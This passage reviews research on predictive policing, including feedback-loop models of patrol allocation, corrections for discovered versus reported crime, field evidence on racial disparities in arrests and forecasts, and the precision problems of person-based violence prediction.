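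This is runaway feedback, but the proof concerns what happens eventually. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the number of black balls would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before they made up 90% of the urn. At roughly one discovery every nine days, that would take billions of years. The feedback is much faster if the areas differ more. It is also much faster if the model discards old records, because records from before the forecasts began slow changes in the split. In their simulations, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day to roughly approximate PredPol's limited memory. They used estimated drug crime in Oakland, where the gap between the areas was larger. They ran each simulation for 1,000 days, and patrols converged on the area with more crime.

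### How much difference reports make

Residents can report a crime in either area wherever the officer is, so the records also include crime that patrols did not find. Ensign and colleagues calculated how much this helps, using the estimates of drug use from Lum and Isaac's Oakland study. Area A had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and area B had 2.82, so A should get 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%, of the patrols. They assumed that residents report crimes in proportion to these rates, that officers discover crimes in the same proportion when they visit, and that reported and discovered incidents each have half the weight in the data.

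Every day, then, residents of A add 1.845 to the records, and the officer adds another 1.845 when visiting. For B, both figures are 1.41. If patrols start at the correct split, A gains an average of 1.845 + 0.567 × 1.845, or 2.89 a day, and B gains 1.41 + 0.433 × 1.41, or 2.02. A's share of the new records is therefore 58.9%. Once patrols match that share, A's share of new records rises to 59.6%, then to 59.8%, and the steps keep shrinking. The process stops where the share of patrols equals the share of records they produce:

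> x = 1.845(1 + x) / [1.845(1 + x) + 1.41(2 − x)]

This rearranges to 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 0.599. Area A gets 59.9% of the patrols, about three percentage points too many. If the records contained only discovered incidents, Area A would get 100%.

The error grows with the gap between the areas. Ensign and colleagues also paired area A with a randomly chosen area that had an estimated 2.36 incidents a day but only seven on record. A's correct share is then 61.0%, but the same equation settles at 65.9%.

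The table gives solutions to the equation for the first pair of areas with other mixes of data. With equal weights, only about a third of recorded incidents are discoveries, because residents report from both areas every day while the officer can be in just one.

| Share of records that officers discovered | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% (correct) |
| 5% | 57.0% |
| 34% | 59.9% |
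| 68% | 68.3% |
| 83% | 77.6% |
| All | 100% |

In the research cited earlier on who reports crime, police at the scene made about 6% of reports. At that share, the feedback loop would have little effect in this model. Drug possession belongs near the bottom of the table, since officers discover most of it themselves. Supporters can therefore be right that victims' reports protect a burglary forecast, while critics are right to warn of runaway feedback from drug arrests. A department that combines many offences in one forecast would have to find out how many of its records came from crimes that officers discovered themselves.

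### Correcting the records for patrols

Ensign and colleagues propose giving a discovered crime less weight the more often police patrol the area where they found it. If areas A and B have equal crime, an officer who spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on one day in ten, will record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The department corrects for this by deleting each record with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols, which is 90% for A and 10% for B. About nine records remain for each area, which reflects their equal crime.

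Deleting records leaves only 18 of the original 100. A department could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, so that 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both come to 100. Statisticians adjust survey responses the same way when some people were more likely to be picked than others.

Reports do not need this discount. However, when the officer is in A, the records for B contain only reports, counted at half weight, so B would still look safer than it is. Ensign and colleagues therefore count reports from the unvisited area at full weight.

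The researchers tested the correction on PredPol's published formula, using the same Oakland areas and simulated crimes. Each simulated day, the formula predicted a crime rate for each area from the previous 180 days of records. The officer's chance of going to an area equaled that area's share of the predicted total. The researchers ran the year-long simulation 300 times. Without the correction, patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level, while with it they fluctuated around that level, though the forecasts were still noisy. When the researchers added reported incidents, the uncorrected formula still seemed prone to runaway feedback, and the correction again appeared to work.

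The correction changes only the data that go into the formula, so a department could apply it to software whose workings the vendor keeps secret. It would need two kinds of information:

- **The source of each record.** The database has to show whether a resident reported the crime or an officer discovered it. The data that Los Angeles sent to its model did not.
- **Where officers went.** The log has to cover all patrol time, including visits that no forecast prompted. The forecasts themselves are a poor substitute, since officers may ignore them, as Plainfield's did.

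Even with perfect logs, the method works poorly where police seldom go. If an area gets 1% of patrols, one discovery there counts as a hundred, so a lucky find could change the forecast's rankings. If officers never visit, there are no discoveries to multiply. To keep its estimates accurate, the department would have to send some patrols to places that the forecast ranks low. HunchLab already varied its boxes slightly at random, which would help a little.

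*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) models an algorithm that divides officers between groups of people and has data only on the crimes those officers find. If the designers assume nothing about how crime varies, any method that is sure to reach a fair allocation has to send vast numbers of officers to each group in turn. They need far less of this exploration if they can assume that crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent random events. If that assumption is right, allocating officers each day by the current best estimate eventually produces a fair allocation.

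### What the urn leaves out

Other proposed remedies for feedback also rest on assumptions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes them as largely ad hoc and says a rigorous theory of feedback in such systems is still missing. It starts to develop one by classifying feedback loops with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how connected systems change over time. The urn model makes four assumptions that matter for policing.

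Ensign and colleagues treat patrols in proportion to crime as the right outcome. They justify this with a special case in which there are exactly enough officers to stop all crime. A commander with one car for two areas might reasonably prefer a different allocation. If the aim is to catch as many offenders as possible, the best plan in the 10% and 11% example is to send the car to B every day, which is also the result of runaway feedback.

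The loop is still a bad way to reach that plan. When the areas have equal crime, it favours one because of old records or luck. And once the officer has stopped visiting A, new crime there would not appear in the discovered incidents, so the officer would keep going to B even if crime in A rose to 20%.

Real forecasts, as Brantingham describes them, mark the sites with the highest risk rather than aiming for proportional patrols. If three boxes have five, four and one expected crimes and there is one car, the first box gets every patrol even when the records are perfect, so this rule concentrates police even without feedback. It also makes extra discoveries, like misclassified crimes, matter most for boxes near the cut-off.

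The second assumption is that reports and discoveries both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption one of their most crucial and warn that their solutions might not work without it. Correcting for patrols would not correct for uneven reporting by victims. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) addresses uneven reporting with a way to fit self-exciting models when crimes are missing from the data. It demonstrates the method on a simulated city much like Akpinar and colleagues' simulated Bogotá, using reporting rates for each district, which few police departments have.

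Third, the urn has only two colours, each standing for one area. Ensign and colleagues expect their results to hold for more areas, but they also expect technical problems because the probabilities would be much smaller. In a city of 5,000 boxes, most boxes would have so few patrols that the weights in the correction would become enormous. The fourth assumption, that patrols find crime but never prevent it, can change the direction of the loop.

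### When patrols prevent crime

*Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019), which studies how to allocate patrols against opportunistic crime, calls police data censored because police don't see the crimes that patrols prevent. Patrols lower the next forecast when they prevent crime and raise it when they discover crime, so the net effect depends on the offence.

The table shows invented figures for one month in one neighbourhood. Extra patrols prevent a fifth of burglaries and a fifth of drug possession offences. Residents report 40% of burglaries and 5% of drug possession offences, with or without the extra patrols.

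| | Burglary | Drug possession |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes without extra patrols | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded without extra patrols | 40 | 5 |
| Crimes with extra patrols | 80 | 80 |
| Residents report | 32 | 4 |
| Officers discover | 1 | 16 |
| Recorded with extra patrols | 33 | 20 |

Crime falls equally in both columns, but in the records a model uses, burglary falls by a sixth and drug possession rises fourfold. For burglary, patrols lead to eight fewer reports and one more discovery, so the forecast drops, the police leave, and the burglars may come back. For drug possession, patrols lead to one fewer report and sixteen more discoveries, so the forecast sends more police. The usual account of a feedback loop that keeps sending officers to the same streets therefore fits drug possession much better than burglary.

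A lower burglary forecast does not show whether a box has become safe or is safe only while a police car is there. To find out, a department could randomly choose some high-ranked boxes to go without extra patrols and compare them with the rest. Residents of the boxes left out might object.

*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026) simulates burglars and police moving between houses. Each burglary makes the house and its neighbours more attractive to burglars for a while, as in the self-exciting model. Police presence makes burglary less likely. Officers move towards places with more crime, but the crime data reach them after a delay.

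The results depended heavily on the length of the delay, which Hao and colleagues measure against the time that the extra risk after a burglary takes to fade. With a delay of half the fading time, police responded quickly enough for crime to settle at an even level across the map. With a delay of five times the fading time, crime rose and fell in cycles, because police suppressed one hot spot but were too late to stop another from forming elsewhere. In one version of the model, these cycles began at a delay of about two and a half times the fading time. With a delay of fifty times the fading time, the data were so out of date that patrols had little connection with current crime, and hot spots moved about erratically.

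The equations treat the delay as a running average in which older crimes gradually count for less. A forecast that relies on a year of records, as PredPol's background rate does, could therefore behave like one with a long delay even if it were updated with new crimes every hour.

Police can do better by following late data than by keeping to a fixed plan. Hao and colleagues used a model to compare three ways of deploying the same number of police, starting after hot spots had formed. Average crime, in the model's units, was about 1.20 when police stayed where the hot spots had first been, 1.03 when they followed data with a delay of five, and 0.92 when they knew about all crime immediately and could position themselves perfectly, which no real force can do.

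These figures come from a simulated city whose police eventually learn of every crime, so the model leaves out the discovery effect that drives the urn model. The evidence from a real city is slight. Hao and colleagues mapped burglary in Chicago for the last two quarters of 2025 and found that hot spots had moved, which older models without a changing police response do not explain. But the number of officers assigned to each beat hardly changed between the quarters. Patrols may have moved within beats, but the maps cannot show that police caused the burglaries to move. The researchers offer the maps only as a reason to build their model.

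### Whether the formula itself is to blame

Most accounts of the feedback loop begin with biased records. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tested whether PredPol's formula would create hot spots even without biased records. They ran it on crimes scattered at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so no cell was more dangerous than another.

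In the main simulations, police recorded a baseline of 30% of crimes everywhere, a figure based on comparing police data with the national crime survey. Each day, the formula made a forecast from the recorded crimes, and police then recorded a larger share of crime in cells with higher forecasts. The increase was zero in cells with forecasts far below average and rose gradually to a maximum in cells with forecasts far above it.

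The loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had split into two groups, one heavily policed and one not, although crime was still random and evenly spread. A cell that happened to have a few high-crime days drew extra police, who recorded more of its crime, so its forecast stayed high after crime had returned to normal. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-run fairness of such systems, also describes how a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction can start the process.

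Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased feedback loop on its own, but two of their other tests suggest that the formula keeps the loop going only after police have changed the records. When patrols added nothing to the records, the formula usually treated random crime correctly as background. When patrols added only a little and police already recorded more crime everywhere, the cells did not split.

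Semsar and colleagues object that the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked regions, so hot spots would have appeared even if the model had ranked all regions equally, and the cause may have been a shortage of police. This is a fair criticism of any simulation that works that way, but there is no mention of such a limit in the published description of the method, where recording rose gradually with the forecast. Their stronger objection is that in the test without police records, Chapman and colleagues changed the data but kept the model, and the hot spots disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the model.

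One run of the simulation also had an unrealistic amount of crime, with 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell. The whole Foothill division in Los Angeles recorded between five and six target crimes a day during the trial there. Chapman and colleagues ran a more realistic version using crime figures from the London borough of Hackney. With far fewer crimes, the feedback loop was weaker, but recorded crime also bore little relation to true crime. They call their results on feedback inconclusive.

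A police chief with no software can produce the same loop. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) models an official who divides police time between two groups of people. The number of crimes police catch in each group depends on how much crime its members commit and how much time police spend on them. The official treats these numbers as evidence of who commits crime, without fully allowing for how much time police spent on each group.

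Suppose group A's crime rate is 10% higher than group B's. In the model's main example, an official who knew this would spend 52.4% of police time on group A, while one who made only half the necessary allowance for police time would spend 57.1%. The mistake triples the departure from an even split, but police do not end up spending all their time on A. If the crime rates are equal and the official has no prejudice, time drifts back towards an even split because the official makes some allowance for past patrols. This never happens in the urn model, which makes no such allowance.

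Prejudice can also start the loop. An official who dislikes group A sends more police to that group, sees more arrests, and comes to believe sincerely that its members commit more crime. In a version of the model with several officers who learn from one another's arrests, one officer's bias makes the others police the group more heavily too. Hübert and Little also tried a version in which patrols deter crime, but this did not fundamentally change their argument. The model fits the drug column above because all its crime data come from police activity. They say it applies less well to crimes that people nearly always report.

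In later work, Hübert and Little (2025) add a second loop, outside working hours, in *Social segregation, inter-group contact, and discriminatory policing*. In their model, officers do not fully separate what they see on duty from what they see in their social lives. They think too well of the groups they socialise with and too badly of the groups they police, and they then choose to spend more of their free time with people they already view favourably.

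Giving up the software would not break either loop. In a 2023 paper, Hübert and Little suggest giving officers accurate information about crime rates from a source outside the police that they trust. If officers police a group too heavily because they have misread their own records, this information should reduce the disparity. If the disparity does not shrink, it must have another cause.

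## Evidence of skewed policing from real cities

Simulations can show how forecasts might skew policing. To find out whether forecasts have skewed it, researchers need to know whom police would have stopped and arrested without them. If 60% of the people arrested in a district are Black both before and after police adopt forecasts, the software has probably changed little, even if the 60% is itself unfair. If the share rises to 70%, the software is one of several possible causes. A good comparison is hard to find, partly because police departments seldom release records of where their officers went.

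### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

In a Los Angeles trial from 2011 to 2013, officers randomly received either an algorithm's map or an analyst's each day. In 2018 Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had founded PredPol, used the trial to test whether the algorithm had changed whom police arrested. They counted arrests for every kind of offence, not only the burglaries and vehicle crimes on the maps.

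The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. If the type of map made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time for all arrests and 40% of the time for arrests inside the boxes. Total arrests were about the same on both kinds of day in Foothill and North Hollywood, and slightly lower on algorithm days in Southwest, though that difference could have been due to chance.

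In all three divisions, police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. To check, they divided the arrests in the boxes by the crimes recorded there.

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes in the analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes in the algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
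| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The difference was statistically significant only in Foothill, where the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime. These figures support the researchers' explanation, as does the accuracy test in Southwest, where the algorithm's boxes captured about twice as much crime as the analyst's. But people who lived in or walked through the algorithm's boxes saw twice as many arrests.

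Arrest totals for whole divisions can hide large changes inside the boxes. If the boxes accounted for 3% of a division's arrests, doubling the arrests there would raise the total by only 3%. The racial comparison inside the boxes is therefore more relevant, but it rests on far fewer arrests and could have missed a modest difference.

The trial tested whether the algorithm added bias to what police were already doing. Suppose that under fair policing, 40 of every 100 people arrested in a division would be Black, but officers' habits raise the number to 60 whether or not their map comes from the algorithm. The trial would find 60 with either map and report no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

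The trial could not test long-run feedback either. The maps alternated at random within each division, and whatever officers recorded on an algorithm day went into the same database that the analyst consulted the next day, so a feedback loop would have affected both maps. The experiment also lasted only five and a half to eight months in each division, and the model used offences that police seldom discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a department bases its forecasts on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

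Arrests are also a small part of policing. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6% end in arrest. Officers might have stopped and searched more people in the algorithm's boxes without making more arrests. The researchers think this is unlikely, but they lacked the data to rule it out.

### Boxes that dropped off the map

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied what happens to a street when police mark it for patrol, which a comparison of two maps cannot show. The study covers an American jurisdiction that used PredPol and that Jabri agreed not to name. The jurisdiction has more than a million residents, of whom 15–20% are Black and 40–45% White. The software marked 24 boxes per district for each shift, and officers were to patrol them between calls.

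Until 20 November 2019, the daytime forecasts used vehicle break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies, assaults and calls about gunfire. The jurisdiction then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the ranking and replaced some of the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol's system kept calculating the old ranking, but officers no longer saw it.

A box with frequent car break-ins might be on the map in October, and officers would visit it between calls. In December it would still make the old list, but boxes with many house burglaries would have pushed it off the new one. Police would then stop sending officers there for a reason unrelated to any change in the box. Jabri compared boxes on the old list before the change with boxes on it afterwards, when officers received only those also on the new list. The analysis adjusted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crime and changes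 across its district.

Marking a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, compared with an average of 9.3 in marked boxes. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about 6 fewer incidents. Jabri also found a reduction when including the eight surrounding boxes, so offenders do not seem to have simply moved there.

The effects on arrests differed by race for some offences. The table shows Jabri's estimates of how many arrests police would have made without receiving the boxes, and how much receiving them changed that number.

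| Arrests per 1,000 boxes per shift | White people, if unmarked | Change when marked | Black people, if unmarked | Change when marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violent crime | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| Serious violent crime, with surrounding boxes | 0.94 | −0.64 | 1.95 | +0.47 |
| Serious property crime | 0.55 | −0.55 | 1.27 | −0.89 |

For violent crime, the racial gap widened mainly because police arrested fewer White people. Neither change in arrests of Black people was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two groups' percentage changes was statistically significant when Jabri included the surrounding boxes, but only marginally significant in the marked boxes alone. For property crime, the racial difference was not significant.

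For traffic incidents, by contrast, there was weak evidence that police arrested more Black people in marked boxes, and the difference between Black and White people was barely statistically significant. Officers have more discretion over traffic stops than over robberies, so one would expect prejudice to affect traffic arrests most.

Jabri interprets these results as consistent with enforcement becoming more racially disproportionate when police mark a place. For violent crime, patrols may instead have deterred White offenders more than Black offenders, and the arrest figures alone cannot rule this out. The estimates are also imprecise. One implies that marking a box eliminated property-crime arrests of White people, which suggests that it is based on very few arrests.

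The jurisdiction did not record where its patrol cars went, so Jabri measured the effect of marking a box on the map rather than the effect of the time police spent there. An analyst who marked the same boxes might have produced the same changes in crime and arrests. The study is therefore stronger evidence about sending officers to small areas than about letting software choose those areas.

**The direction of feedback.** Jabri's results are field evidence that feedback can run in opposite directions for different crimes. Serious property and violent crime fell in marked boxes, which would lower the boxes' next forecasts. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.5. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to report shots when police are nearby, or that officers may hear the shots and call them in. The jurisdiction used these calls in its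 forecasts, so the increase would tend to keep a box on the map.

There was also weak evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000, from an average of 1.7. The forecasts did not use traffic incidents, but if the jurisdiction had added them, they would also have drawn police back to the same boxes.

The fall in serious crime was about five times the rise in gunfire calls. If the software gave each incident similar weight, the combined records would more likely have moved patrols away from a box than kept them there. This comparison is rough because Jabri's measure of serious crime includes burglaries that the original forecasts left out.

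### Unequal forecasts and unequal crime

The broadest evidence about where forecasts fell comes from a 2021 investigation by The Markup and the technology news site Gizmodo. Gizmodo had found PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server, and the journalists analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They compared the number of forecasts in each small census area with the race and income of its residents.

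In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the areas with the most forecasts had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. The table gives the results for each group separately. "Most" and "fewest" mean the top and bottom 5% of areas.

| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in areas with the most forecasts | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in areas with the fewest |
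|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

Low-income households were also over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. The relationship was weaker when all areas were included. The typical correlation between forecasts and the size of a racial group was then 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for White residents, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

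The census areas were much larger than PredPol's boxes, which may have hidden some of the pattern. The Markup looked more closely at 46 mostly White areas where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 36 of them, the forecasts concentrated on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents. Ten jurisdictions, however, did not follow the general trend. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in wealthier White neighbourhoods.

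One of the most heavily targeted places was a public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas. PredPol forecast 3,276 assaults there in 614 days, or about five a day. Police made 31 arrests at the complex in that time, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the department had set up too many shifts and so received duplicate forecasts.

None of this shows that forecasts changed whom police stopped or arrested. Eleven departments gave The Markup arrest records, and arrest rates in the areas PredPol targeted were the same on days with a forecast as on days without one. Officers may have ignored the forecasts or already been patrolling those streets. In all eleven jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole, which fits The Markup's conclusion that the software at best reproduced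 existing policing.

MacDonald said this was because residents of the targeted areas reported more crime. The journalist Jesse Singal objected that The Markup and Gizmodo had emphasised racial differences in reporting crime while ignoring much larger differences in who becomes a victim. In 2008, Black Americans were about 2.2 times as likely as White Americans to be victims of a completed violent crime. Between 2006 and 2010, 54% of Black victims of violent crime told the police, compared with 46% of White victims.

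By these figures, for every 100 White victims of violent crime, there are roughly 220 victims in a Black population of the same size. Police would hear about 46 of the White victims and 119 of the Black victims, so the Black victimization rate would appear to be 2.6 times the White rate instead of 2.2 times. Differences in reporting would exaggerate the gap, but most of it would be real.

This is a good objection to treating unequal forecasts as proof of bias. But it does not show that PredPol's forecasts were proportionate, because national figures for violence are weak evidence about burglary or car theft in a particular city. A fair test would compare each area's forecasts with an independent measure of its crime. Neither Singal nor the 2021 investigation did this.

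A map marks only the highest-ranked boxes, so even accurate forecasts could send every patrol to one neighbourhood when the next has half as much burglary. PredPol's founders estimated that their formula would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, if police had used it there.

Residents may not regard the extra patrols as a burden. In a 2021 survey of Cook County, Illinois, which Singal cites, 46% of Black residents and 49% of Hispanic residents thought their neighbourhood had too few police, compared with 26% of White residents.

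Some research suggests that poorer areas receive too little help when crime rises. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Victor Rotaru and colleagues that linked disadvantage to biased enforcement in Chicago. To examine how police responded to crime, Rotaru's team raised the crime rate in a forecasting model by 10%. Predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones.

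The team found a similar pattern in real records from 2014 to 2017. Between late winter and summer, crime rose by about the same percentage in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the rich areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers suspect that police under pressure shift resources towards wealthier neighbourhoods, but they could not observe this because they had no data on where officers were. Such a bias would exist with or without forecasts, and a trial like the one in Los Angeles would not detect it.

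### Forecasts and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

A city that stops using forecasts may well go back to ordinary hot-spot maps, so the fairness of those maps matters too. Semsar and colleagues used a simulation based on Baltimore's crime records to compare PredPol's published formula with two hot-spot maps of past crime, one covering the latest month and the other starting with a year of records.

The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and lasted 300 days. Each day, a model distributed officers among the city's neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together would detect 75% of crimes there. The researchers added the detected crimes to the data for the next day's map. In some settings, they also added a random 40% of all crimes to represent residents' reports. They ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, with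 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

PredPol's formula did better on average over the 300 days. Its patrols detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, the formula had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average shares of police, and in six it had the smallest gap in police relative to crime. The one-year map usually had the largest racial gaps.

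However, the formula's advantage may not have lasted. By the final day, the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six of the eight settings. Inequality between neighbourhoods also grew in more settings under PredPol's formula than under either hot-spot map.

| Settings, out of eight, in which the measure worsened over time | PredPol's formula | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
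| Inequality in police numbers between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Most measures also changed fastest under PredPol's formula. The exception was the racial gap in shares of police, which changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings. A model that started out fairer could therefore end up less fair after several years, but the simulation was too short to show whether it would. Semsar and colleagues did not extend it because it would have become hard to separate the effects of feedback from changes in Baltimore's real crime pattern.

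The direction of the racial bias depended on the crimes in the data. PredPol's patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it covered all crimes. With all crimes, the neighbourhoods most often given more than their share of police included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. Sandtown-Winchester, a mostly Black neighbourhood, also received too many officers. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most simulations.

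Such a shift can make a biased system appear to improve. If Black neighbourhoods start with too many officers and patrols keep drifting towards White ones, the racial gap narrows to zero and then widens in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues found that whenever a racial gap shrank, patrols had started out concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's.

The simulation probably exaggerates feedback. It lets a single officer detect half of all crimes in a neighbourhood, including burglaries, which police seldom discover on their own. Like the urn model, it leaves out deterrence. The researchers treated Baltimore's records as a complete account of its crime and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which removes one of the main sources of bias in a real city. The comparison between models is more useful than the amount of bias measured in any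 one of them.

To test the effect of uneven gaps in crime records, Jiang and colleagues trained a different model on Chicago crimes from 2022 to 2024, then deleted half or all of the records from communities where one ethnic group was the majority. That group's share of the model's false alarms generally fell, and its share of missed crimes rose. The changes were largest for Black residents, while removing records from the city's one mostly Asian community made little difference. As in the Bogotá simulation, the model missed crime where records were missing. However, the deletions were far more drastic than ordinary under-reporting, and the study measured forecasting errors, not police actions.

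### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether forecasts skew policing by randomly assigning whole police districts to one of three methods for at least two years. One group would use a forecasting model, another a simple map of the past year's crimes, and the third officers' usual judgement. Each district would forecast from its own records, so that any feedback loop could develop without affecting other districts. The first two groups would patrol the same number of map boxes for the same number of hours.

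Police would need to log the movements of every patrol car and record the race of everyone they stopped, searched or arrested. They would also need to note whether each crime was reported to them or they discovered it themselves. Researchers would measure crime independently by regularly surveying residents about what had happened to them and where. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking police records against victim surveys or calls for service. Surveys are the better check because calls depend on people's willingness to contact the police.

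The researchers could then compare police activity with crime in each group of districts.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Black residents face more stops, relative to surveyed crime, in forecast districts than in districts with simple maps | The model adds bias |
| That difference grows from year to year | A feedback loop is at work |
| Stops are equally out of proportion to crime under all three methods | The bias comes from policing in general |
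| Stops are in proportion to crime under all three methods | Unequal policing reflects unequal crime |

Counting stops as well as arrests would make small changes easier to detect. If Black people made up 60% of those stopped in one group of districts and 63% in another, a study would need roughly 4,000 stops in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because the same officers make many of the stops in a district. The Philadelphia experiment, with twenty districts, could not reliably detect even large changes in crime, so a study of stops would probably have to include several cities.

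Jiang and colleagues cite a randomized trial of forecasting in Montevideo, Uruguay, in which an American system did not reduce crime significantly more than local analysts did. Access to patrol records may be a bigger obstacle to such trials than randomization. The Markup sent more than 100 requests for records to 43 agencies, and nearly all refused to release data on officers' visits to the forecast boxes. Police in Portage, Michigan, supplied two days of data out of almost three years. Departments in a new trial would have to agree to share their patrol logs before it began.

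## Forecasts about named people

A person-based forecast concerns one individual, who may face a home visit, a traffic stop or a harsher charge because of it. A patrol box, by contrast, covers everyone on a street, and most of them never learn that a model chose it. Burglary maps count crimes that residents mostly reported, but a person's score depends largely on past arrests and other contacts with police. Officers' earlier decisions about whom to stop therefore become evidence of what that person will do next.

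### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose police have records on 10,000 people, 100 of whom will commit a serious violent offence in the next two years. A model flags 70 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 495 | 565 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,405 | 9,435 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model's *precision*, the share of people flagged as high risk who go on to offend, is 70 out of 565, or about 12%. A flagged person is twelve times as likely to offend as the average person in the records, but seven out of eight flagged people will not offend.

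Precision falls as the event gets rarer. If only ten of the 10,000 were going to offend, the same model would flag seven of them and about 500 other people, a precision of 1.4%. Murder is rarer still in most populations. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) note in *Predictions put into practice* that even someone at very high risk of homicide might face a risk of only 1% a year.

High precision for a rare crime should therefore arouse suspicion. In the example above, a model that caught 70 offenders with 70% precision could wrongly flag only 30 people out of 9,900. In August 2020 Wired reported on a British model for predicting who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. West Midlands Police led the project, with Home Office funding. The developers had claimed a precision of 70% or more, but then found a coding error in the training data. Once they corrected it, precision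 fell below 20%, and the police dropped the model without using it.

Newer British research has produced figures similar to the corrected ones. In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police data could help probation staff judge who might commit serious violence. Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, studied 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. They checked who, over the next nine years, was convicted of homicide or another non-sexual offence that caused death or serious harm, leaving out most driving offences.

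| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of serious violence within nine years | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Precision, on people the model had not seen | 18% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy, on people the model had not seen | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of a model that flags nobody | 95.5% | 98.1% |

Accuracy, the share of all people whom a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of how well it predicts a rare crime. In this study, a model that flagged nobody would have been more accurate. Precision, the share of flagged people who are later convicted, is more useful. Flagged men were four times as likely to be convicted as men in the study generally, but 82% of them were not convicted in nine years. Probation officers may have kept some of these men out of trouble, since the riskiest offenders get the most supervision.

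### The dispute over the homicide project

The ministry's research became public in April 2025, when newspapers described it as a murder prediction tool. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* that Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. It also reported that internal documents referred to the system's "future operationalisation", and demanded that the ministry stop the work.

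Officials had given a different account in the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to an enquiry about the project. They wrote that the project was for research only, that police would not receive the predictions, and that the ministry had obtained police data only on people with a conviction. The accounts may overlap, since someone with a conviction can also appear in police records as a victim or witness. The finished study used local police data on only about 8% of the people it covered, around 23,000.

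Those data did not measurably improve the ministry's predictions, though Setchi and colleagues had too few records to rule out a benefit. The ministry had also expected health data to be a strong predictor, according to Statewatch. For men, no health variable was among the 100 most useful. Violence in prison was a much better predictor. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

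The ministry published the study on 16 December 2025 as research, with no plan for a murder prediction tool. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to the risk scores that probation staff already use, which could affect people on probation. They also encourage police forces to develop their own predictors of serious violence, preferably limited to people with convictions. Durham's police used such a model from 2016 to 2021, Avon and Somerset has its own models, and West Midlands Police was testing two more when the study came out.

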